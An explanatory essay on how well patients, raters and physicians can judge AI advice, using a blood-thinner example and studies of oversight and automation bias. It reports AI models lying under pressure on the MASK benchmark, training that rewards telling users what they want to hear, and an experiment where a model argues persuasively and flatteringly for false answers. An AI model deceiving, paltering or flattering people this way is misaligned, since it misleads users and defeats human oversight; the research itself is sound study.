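# Who can judge whether an AI is lying or giving good advice, and the limits of human oversight of AI outputs

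## What has to be judged when an AI gives advice?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what AI systems produce and correct or reject what is wrong. Much of the recent work on it concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text. People now ask chatbots about medicines, contracts and savings, often because they cannot work out the answer themselves. The companies that build the models also use people's ratings of answers to train a model and to help decide whether it is fit for release. An *evaluator* is anyone or anything that judges an AI's output, such as a patient, a doctor, a paid rater or another AI.

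An answer can be good in one respect and bad in another, so it matters what exactly the evaluator is judging.

### Four questions about one reply

A woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because her irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) could otherwise send a clot to her brain. She has an operation next month and asks a chatbot whether to stop the drug first. It tells her to stop two days before and says that patients in a large study did this safely.

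Like her, about one in six patients on long-term treatment with this class of drug need a plan for an operation or procedure each year, according to *Effect of Direct Oral Anticoagulant, Patient, and Surgery Characteristics on Clinical Outcomes*. Pausing the drug for too long risks a clot, and not pausing it for long enough risks bleeding.

An evaluator can ask whether each claim in the reply is true. The study exists. It is called PAUSE, and James Douketis of McMaster University described its plan in DocWire News' *Interrupting Direct Oral Anticoagulants for Surgery Is Safe and Effective*. Patients stopped taking their anticoagulants one day before a procedure with a low risk of bleeding and two days before one with a high risk. So the two-day figure is right only for procedures with a high risk of bleeding, and the reply leaves that condition out.

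An evaluator can also ask whether the system itself represents the claim as true. Suppose the woman had mentioned that her sister, a nurse, insists on two days. Suppose also that the same chatbot gives one day for her operation whenever someone asks neutrally. Then the reply is at fault for following the sister's view over the chatbot's usual answer, whichever is medically correct.

Whether the advice suits this person has to be judged separately. *Coagulation Tests and Reversal Agents in Patients Treated with Oral Anticoagulants* explains that the PAUSE plan takes account of the drug, the patient's kidney function and the bleeding risk of the procedure. Among patients on apixaban, 2.9% bled after high-risk procedures and 0.59% after low-risk ones such as a tooth extraction. Other medicines need different advice. *Development and validation of a guide for the continuity of care* divides them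 into drugs that patients should keep taking because a sudden stop can do harm, drugs they should suspend because they make anaesthesia or surgery riskier, and drugs that clinicians decide on case by case. A chatbot cannot fit its advice to the operation or the woman's kidney function without details of them, and she may not realise that she should supply those details.

Another thing to judge is whether following the advice turned out well. In PAUSE, 3,007 patients followed the standard plan. Within 30 days, about 42 of them (1.4%) had a major bleed and about 10 (0.33%) had an arterial clot, even though the advice they followed was sound. Someone who stops at the wrong time may well be unharmed. One patient's outcome is therefore weak evidence about the advice she got. By the usual sample-size formula, researchers would need some 1,600 patients on each plan to distinguish a major bleeding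 rate of 1.4% from one twice as high.

The answers can also differ in other ways. Suppose the woman asks whether she could stop her pills for two weeks, and the chatbot replies that of 3,007 patients who interrupted such drugs for surgery, only 0.33% had an arterial clot. The reply is true, but those patients stopped taking the drugs for only a few days, so the figure gives her no reason to think that two weeks is safe. Philosophers use the word *palter* for a true statement that a speaker makes in order to mislead. An evaluator who checks only whether each claim is true will approve the reply.

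### Lies, mistakes and honesty

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement to another person that one believes is false, with the intention that the other person believe it. Under this definition, a lie can turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to mislead his guards, telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but the comrade happens to be there.

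For an AI, a *lie* is a statement that the system itself represents as false but makes so that someone will believe it. A *mistake* is a false statement that the system does not represent as false. If the chatbot gives the wrong interval for apixaban however the question is worded, it has made a mistake.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew the related distinction between truthfulness and honesty. For any statement S:

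- a system is *truthful* if it states S only when S is true;
- it is *honest* if it states S only when it believes S;
- it is *undeluded* if it believes S only when S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful. An honest system can still say false things if its beliefs are wrong, and a palter, a true statement used to mislead, can be both honest and truthful in this narrow sense.

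In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately. They collected 1,500 situations in which an honest answer would conflict with another aim. They recorded what each model stated under that pressure, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact and took its consistent answer as its belief. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, and a belief as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts. Among ten leading models of the time, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60), which shows that a model can know more without being more honest. Because the scenarios put strong pressure on models to lie, the percentages do not show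 how often a model would lie to a patient who asks a plain question.

Evans and colleagues doubted that honesty was the right thing to enforce. It is hard to determine what a machine believes, and a developer who wanted to dodge the rule could build a system whose beliefs were even harder to identify. If training punishes lies but rewards a convenient falsehood, the system can also satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. They therefore defined an AI lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. They proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements unacceptably likely to be false where the system could feasibly have recognised this.

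Enforcing their proposal requires someone who knows the facts, or at least how likely a claim is to be false. Checking honesty, by contrast, requires only a way to find out what the model represents as true, which is why lie detection appeals to people who cannot check the claims themselves.

### What it can mean for a model to "believe" something

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises an objection to this talk of belief. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text, so the paper argues that if the model has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to go together. On that view, the chatbot has no opinion about apixaban that it could state honestly or dishonestly.

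Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this kind of argument confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Whether it does is an empirical question, and they propose four tests for whether an internal state counts as a belief: it should be accurate, be coherent, work the same way across subjects, and actually be used by the model in producing its output. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further and treats ascribing mental states as the reasonable default until a sceptic gives a good reason not to.

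Two recent experiments are relevant here and don't depend on whether a model has a mind. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model sixteen differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. The medical cases concerned whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. A model might be told to recommend the test if the chance of disease exceeded 33%, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, which calls for the same choices. Smolin and Wilder then used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.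 The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether sixteen models from two successive generations could be argued out of five propositions that hardly anyone would give up, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They argued against each proposition over several turns. Some models accepted Barcelona as the capital after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Newer models held out longer, but for each proposition, at least one line of argument worked. Sokol and colleagues counted suspending judgment as giving way, and they did not measure how often such arguments arise in ordinary conversations.

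These findings are compatible. Even with one-off questions, Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in the probability that each of two models gave for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write before answering. A belief in this thin sense is a stable pattern that predicts a model's answers, though it can shift within a conversation. If researchers can find such a pattern, "lie" has a meaning for that model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that honesty has no workable definition where they cannot find one.

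### Ground truth and the false positive rate

Measuring how good an evaluator is requires *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of the AI and the evaluator. For advice, this is often hard to establish. If the woman's operation were a minor procedure, the European Heart Rhythm Association would advise her not to stop her blood thinner at all. Yet in *Perioperative Factor Xa Inhibitor Discontinuation for Patients Undergoing Procedures*, 1,902 patients interrupted such drugs for procedures with minimal or low bleeding risk, and two of them had a major bleed and none had a clot. Both policies look defensible, so if only one counted as correct, sensible advice would be marked wrong.

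Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız (2026), in *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, encountered the same difficulty with almost exactly the woman's question. They gave four models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus) 100 invented surgical cases, and two experienced anaesthesiologists rated the replies without being told which model wrote each one. Depending on the model, the raters found the decision on stopping the drug appropriate in 91 to 99% of cases and the timing appropriate in 56 to 94.5%. But they said they would apply the recommendation in practice in only 22.5 to 53% of cases, so they would not have followed many of the replies whose decision on stopping the drug they found appropriate.

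The two raters mostly agreed, but they could both be wrong about the same reply, and the study had no independent answer key to check them against. Without one, nobody can use the study to calculate the raters' *false positive rate*, which is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and an evaluator accepts 90% of the right ones, or 63. If the evaluator also accepts 40% of the 30 wrong ones (a false positive rate of 40%), that adds 12 wrong answers, and 63 of the 75 accepted answers are right, or 84%. If the false positive rate is 65%, the evaluator accepts 19.5 wrong answers on average, and only 76% of accepted answers are right. At 90%, the evaluator accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so 70% of accepted answers are right, the same as with no checking.

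In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers accepted and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The formula implies that an evaluator's approval is weaker evidence on hard questions, because fewer of the answers are right to begin with. If only 30 of the 100 answers are right, the better evaluator, with its false positive rate of 40%, approves 27 right answers and 28 wrong ones. An approved answer is then about as likely to be wrong as right. The false positive rate probably rises on hard questions too, since they are also hard for the evaluator.

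### Where people's judgments enter

Evaluators judge a model's answers at several stages, starting in training. After a model has learned to predict text, most developers refine it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) or some variant. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rate them. Usually a second model then learns to predict those ratings, so that training can continue without a person reading every answer. Training adjusts the original model to produce answers that score higher. It rewards true answers only so far as the raters can recognise them, and if raters prefer a confident wrong answer about apixaban to a hesitant right one, the model learns from that preference like any other. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear.

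Before a release, developers and outsiders test the model. If the questions have an answer key, a computer can mark the answers. Otherwise people have to mark them, and testers look for substitutes for ground truth. For example, *An exploratory study of large language models in preoperative anesthesia assessment* (Ping, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots' plans for heart patients with the view of an expert panel. Such panels are slow and expensive. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *benchmarking real work*, argues that test designers therefore favour tasks that are easy to mark. Training also works best on those tasks, so the scores overstate what models can do on other tasks.

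Finally, when the advice is used, the only evaluator is often the woman who asked the question. She knows things about herself that no rater could know during training, and she will learn how the operation went. But she probably cannot tell whether the interval is right. A paid rater may be able to look up the interval but have no patient to fit it to and no outcome to learn from.

How much any of them can do depends on the kind of task. The alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote about "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in November 2024, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses the same terms. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, so people can verify an answer and experts reliably agree on it. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some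 fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph has a bus in it, though few could write down the rule. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgment on them is systematically flawed, because an evaluator's approval is then no longer a sign that the answer is correct.

The woman's question has a crisp part, what interval PAUSE used before a high-risk operation, and a fuzzy part, whether to put off surgery for a frail patient with failing kidneys and a recent clot. The models in the study by Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız disagreed on such decisions about surgery. Claude never recommended postponing, while DeepSeek and Qwen each did so in 47 of the same 100 cases. The raters gave three of the four models lower scores in the 48 cases marked beforehand as grey areas than in the standard cases.

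Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*, a term that goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which also used "scalable supervision". The paper gives the example of an office cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside a stray phone. The robot could ask people whether they had lost anything, but they wouldn't want to be asked constantly, so it has to learn the right behaviour from rare checks. The people in this example can answer the robot's question correctly, and the difficulty is that frequent checks would take too much of their time.

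By 2022 the emphasis had shifted to supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, which is how Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem. If a chatbot advises on blood thinners, an anaesthesiologist with time to read every reply would solve the 2016 problem, but the 2022 problem would remain if the anaesthesiologist could not tell which replies were wrong.

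## How well can ordinary people judge AI advice?

The woman who asks a chatbot about apixaban needs advice because she lacks medical knowledge, which also makes it hard for her to tell good advice from bad. The problem is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how a layman could tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree and there is no time to become an expert too.

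### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five things that might help:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- the opinion of people qualified to judge the experts, including credentials such as degrees and licences;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

A chatbot will supply arguments for as long as the user keeps asking, but Goldman doubted that novices can judge most expert arguments on their merits, because the premises usually depend on specialist knowledge. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, which is some evidence of who knows more. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since well-coached witnesses give them too. A chatbot writes quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right, and there is usually no rival in the conversation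 to raise objections.

How much agreement is worth depends on whether the advisers reached their views separately. Suppose an adviser endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Hearing that endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true (0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2). If a second adviser, Y, then agrees with the first, X, the odds should change by a further factor of

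P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim false).

If Y is equally good and works independently, this factor is also 2, and a claim that started at even odds is now 80% likely to be true. If Y would agree with X just as readily when the claim is false, the factor is 1 and the claim stays at 67%. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so even a thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's word. Someone who puts the same question to two chatbots doesn't know how independent their answers are. The models have probably learned from much of the same text and may share its errors. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two chatbots contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

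People often rely on credentials when they take professional advice. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, point out that a client need not assess a lawyer's advice personally, because lawyers are licensed, bound by ethical rules, and may have to pay damages if their advice is wrong. A chatbot has no such backing. Its closest equivalent is its exam results, which only measure how well it answers exam questions.

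A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Chatbot users know that a company sells the product, but they can seldom tell whether that has affected a particular answer.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. For example, hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who has repeatedly seen someone's predictions come true has a reason to trust the next one.

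Much advice is never clearly tested. Economists use the term *credence good* for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example, because the driver can tell that the car now runs but not whether it needed the new part. Advice about how long before surgery to stop taking the blood thinner apixaban is similar, because one safe operation is only weak evidence that the interval was right. Other advice is easy to judge afterwards, such as a recipe or a way to unblock a sink. A user can therefore build up a track record for a chatbot, but on different questions from the ones where she most needs it.

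### Do people learn which AI to trust?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how people judge an adviser's track record. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard, and 90 students in a trial run got only 47% of them right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

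Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model that Jones and colleagues had instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not.

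Share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One they were unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One they were unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students), conversations | Yes | One they were sure of and had right | 67% | – | 21% |
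| 3, conversations | No | One they were sure of and had right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (263 adults deciding), AI adviser | Yes | One they were sure of, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | One they were sure of, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, people who learned the correct answers became slightly warier of a bad adviser. After watching the AI get four questions out of four wrong, 61% still accepted its answer on the fifth. Participants were so unsure of their own answers that around 40% would have been expected to switch by chance. In the second experiment, Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, and the AI's record made no difference.

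The third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and made the AI's task harder. The fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI always argued for a wrong answer to it. With feedback, 67% followed an AI that had been right until then and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

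Everyone who followed the AI in that experiment gave up a correct answer. Feedback protected people from an adviser with a bad record, but people whose feedback confirmed a good record were misled more often than people who got no feedback (67% against 38%). Their trust was understandable, since the adviser had been right four times out of four. A track record helps people decide how far to trust an adviser in general, but they still need another way to spot a good adviser's occasional wrong answer.

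Some participants in the third experiment got only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer, with no conversation. Hints persuaded 17% of people overall, while conversations persuaded 42%. With feedback, people also learned to ignore hints from a bad source (6% followed them, compared with 25% for a good source). People may therefore be able to learn whom to trust from an adviser's track record alone, without any rapport.

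People without feedback could sometimes tell when the AI was wrong. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was arguing for a falsehood. Yet those who had encountered only falsehoods trusted it no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

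These percentages don't measure how often chatbots mislead the public. The AI was told to argue for falsehoods, whereas an ordinary chatbot is usually meant to give a correct answer. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and they had five short conversations with the AI rather than months of use. Still, the condition without feedback is more realistic for credence goods, and in that condition people trusted an AI that was always wrong as much as one that was always right.

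### Truth, fluency and flattery

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults online. Of these, 123 advised other participants, and the remaining 263 made decisions with advice from either one of those people or GPT-5. All the deciders learned the correct answers as they went along. Over all five conversations, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. Trust in the AI began high, so a good record could add little to it. In the first conversation, before the AI had any record, 83% of the people who disagreed with it came round to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers.

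A perfect record helped the AI far more than it helped human advisers. One likely reason is that the humans often defended correct answers badly. They made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the correct answer, compared with 4.8% for the AI. The AI's messages were also about four times as long.

True claims were easier to argue for than false ones when the adviser was human, which helps an evaluator who cannot check the claims. In the fifth conversation, people accepted 65% of the true answers that human advisers argued for and 33% of the false ones. With the AI, they accepted 78% of the true answers and 63% of the false ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If half of an adviser's claims are true, these figures imply that 66% of the claims people accept from a human adviser are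 true, compared with 55% of those they accept from the AI and 50% if they accepted everything.

Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which an AI disagreed with someone and its earlier record could not explain the result. True claims had a larger advantage over false ones when the person had been more confident. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was about one percentage point more likely to succeed with a true claim than with a false one. Among people who were 90% confident, the gap was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to persuade. This offers limited protection, because participants had given only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of.

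In these experiments, the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. Models may just argue better for what they would have said anyway, in which case the true answer's advantage would disappear wherever a model has learned something false.

Flattery was the tactic most closely tied to changing people's minds. Jones and colleagues used another model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When an AI disagreed with someone, the odds that the person switched were 1.55 times as high if it also flattered them. The AI may have flattered people because they were already starting to agree. To make this less likely to affect the result, the team looked at the AI's opening message alone, and the odds were 2.49 times as high. Only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show that it caused the switch. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations,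 against 40% for the older GPT-4.5, and was still very persuasive, so flattery cannot fully explain why the AIs were persuasive.

People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but the AI persuaded them just as easily as others. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. A faulty AI can mislead physicians too.

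### Why people did worse than the chatbot alone

A medical adviser has to find out what is wrong as well as argue for an answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of chatbots in this role with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient in each scenario should consider. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

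When Bean and colleagues gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Part of the drop came from how people described the problem. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the opening message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Models also misread what people told them, and small differences in wording could change the advice a great deal. In an example from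 The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), one user told GPT-4o about the "worst headache ever", which had come on suddenly, with a stiff neck. The model told the user to go to the emergency room, since this could be a brain haemorrhage. It told another user, who had sent a very similar message, to rest in a dark, quiet room. A doctor would have asked how quickly the pain began, but a patient may not know that this matters.

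The remaining drop, from roughly 69% to below 34.5%, happened after a relevant condition had come up in the conversation, when people failed to judge the advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have scored about 34%, so participants' own judgment added very little. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another took a better approach, holding back some information to test the chatbot's suggestions later.

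Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than the results for deciding what to do. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so someone who described their case perfectly and followed the advice exactly would still often have done the wrong thing. People using the models chose correctly in at most 44.2% of cases.

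The trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. In the trial, exam scores were a poor guide to how well users did. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Simulations that replaced the participants with AI "patients" predicted users' results no better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios from the human participants.

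A better chatbot could still help with both failures. If it asked the questions a doctor would ask, it would depend less on the patient's first description. If it suggested fewer wrong conditions, people would have fewer chances to pick one. People would then do better because the advice had improved, but they would be no more able to notice when it was wrong.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete. The ten laypeople, mostly young and well educated,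 are too few to represent the public, but a company relying on ratings like theirs could not have learned which model gave the best medical advice.

### How often people check

People who cannot judge an answer themselves can look for a second source. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites, so some of those who didn't check may simply not have acted on the answer.

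Owens and colleagues studied people with more at stake. They collected 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026 about using AI for their own legal problems, such as a debt, a divorce or a dispute with a landlord. In 17.3% of the accounts, the writer described checking the AI's output independently, against another model, an authoritative legal source or a professional. Fifteen people had compared several models, and one of them described making the models argue with each other. In 30 of the discussions, the writer put the AI's advice to other Reddit users while there was still time to change course. Most accounts mentioned neither kind of check. These figures are a minimum, because some people may have checked without saying so.

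Asking other people can work well if they know the subject. On Reddit's legal forums, 66% of replies discussed the legal substance, compared with 11% on forums about AI. But posts drew an average of 2.5 replies on the legal forums and 38.4 on the AI forums, so most of the discussion took place on the AI forums, where few replies dealt with the law.

The accounts also show that a good outcome can be weak evidence that the advice was correct. Stories of success outnumbered stories of harm by about 20 to 1, though people may be more willing to post about a win. Several writers said that a formal, lawyer-like letter had made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time, and one landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving such a letter. But a landlord may give in to an official-looking letter even if it gets the law wrong. The tenant will probably still take the success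 as a sign that the chatbot gives good advice and rely on it next time, perhaps against an opponent who has a lawyer.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Instead of judging the advice, people might try to judge whether the adviser is lying, which would not require knowing the subject. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), the classic estimate of how well people can tell when others are lying, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. With no training or special aids, people judged 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

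If lies are rare, most of the statements that a judge with these averages calls lies would be true. For example, if 10 statements in 100 were lies, the judge would label about 40 statements as lies, and about 35 of those would be true.

Professional experience seems to help people little in detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no better at it than other people, and that people who were confident in their judgments were no more accurate than those who were hesitant. One cue people rely on is apparent incompetence, which had a correlation of 0.59 with being judged a liar across the studies combined in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011). A chatbot that writes fluent, well-organised prose will rarely seem incompetent, whatever it says.

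The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues gives some evidence that people may be worse at resisting lies from an AI than from other people. Human advisers who argued for a false answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally believed it, but only 26% if they had originally given the correct answer. Knowing that they were defending a falsehood seems to have made them less convincing. GPT-5 could give the correct answers when asked plainly, but it succeeded 63% of the time when arguing for false ones.

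Even people who knew that the AI was unreliable could not tell why. After the first experiment, participants whose adviser had been wrong in all four early conversations rated two explanations on a seven-point scale. They gave 5.7 to the explanation that it had made errors or had incorrect information, and 5.9 to the true explanation, that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The reason affects what a user should do next, because an adviser that is merely ignorant of physics may still be worth asking about something else.

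## Do professionals and appointed overseers catch AI errors?

A doctor who reads a chatbot's advice about apixaban knows more about the drug than the patient does, so she might be expected to reject wrong advice that a lay user would follow. Regulators rely on doctors to do this. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend having a "clinician in the loop", who reviews and approves an AI's outputs before anyone acts on them. This protects patients only if clinicians actually recognise the errors of a machine that is usually right.

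### Automation bias and lost skill

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for the evidence oneself, predates chatbots. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule a system's wrong advice in 33 to 48% of cases. In a 2003 study, correct advice helped physicians read electrocardiograms, but with wrong advice they did far worse than they would have alone.

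Professionals may also lose the skill they need for checking. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an "irony of automation": when a machine does most of the work, its operator gets little practice, yet has to take over in the hardest cases, when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI.

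Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

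### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI they have been using breaks down. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation on each. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents and 11 physicians with more experience.

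The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and then none. In the last ten cases, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. Some participants also classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second set of ten onwards, people did worse with the AI's help than without it. In the last set, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two options, so rejecting the recommendation always gave the right answer. Participants therefore accepted 42% of the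 wrong recommendations, a false positive rate in the same range as in the mammogram study two decades earlier.

After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 said it had. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

Part of the decline would have been hard for anyone to notice. Suppose a physician gets 80% of the recordings right alone, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would agree with the AI on about seven of the first ten recordings, five or six of the next ten, and five of the third ten. With so few cases, and without being told the correct answers, she could easily attribute the drop to chance. But she would agree with the AI on only two of the last ten, which should have been easy to notice.

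Schlicker and colleagues expected people to resist bad advice better if they formed their own view first, a technique called *cognitive forcing*. They randomly assigned half the participants to do this, while the other half saw the AI's recommendation before answering. In the last ten cases, the cognitive forcing group scored 52% and the other group scored 65%. Each group had only 24 people, and scores varied widely within each, so the gap could be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it did harm.

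One possible reason is that participants who kept disagreeing with the AI blamed their own hearing. They had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, and their confidence in their own classifications dropped sooner than their trust in it.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, reports that the order did matter. Physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, especially if it came with an explanation. The AI in the heart sound trial gave only a one-word verdict. An explanation may influence a physician more when she reads it first, though nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.
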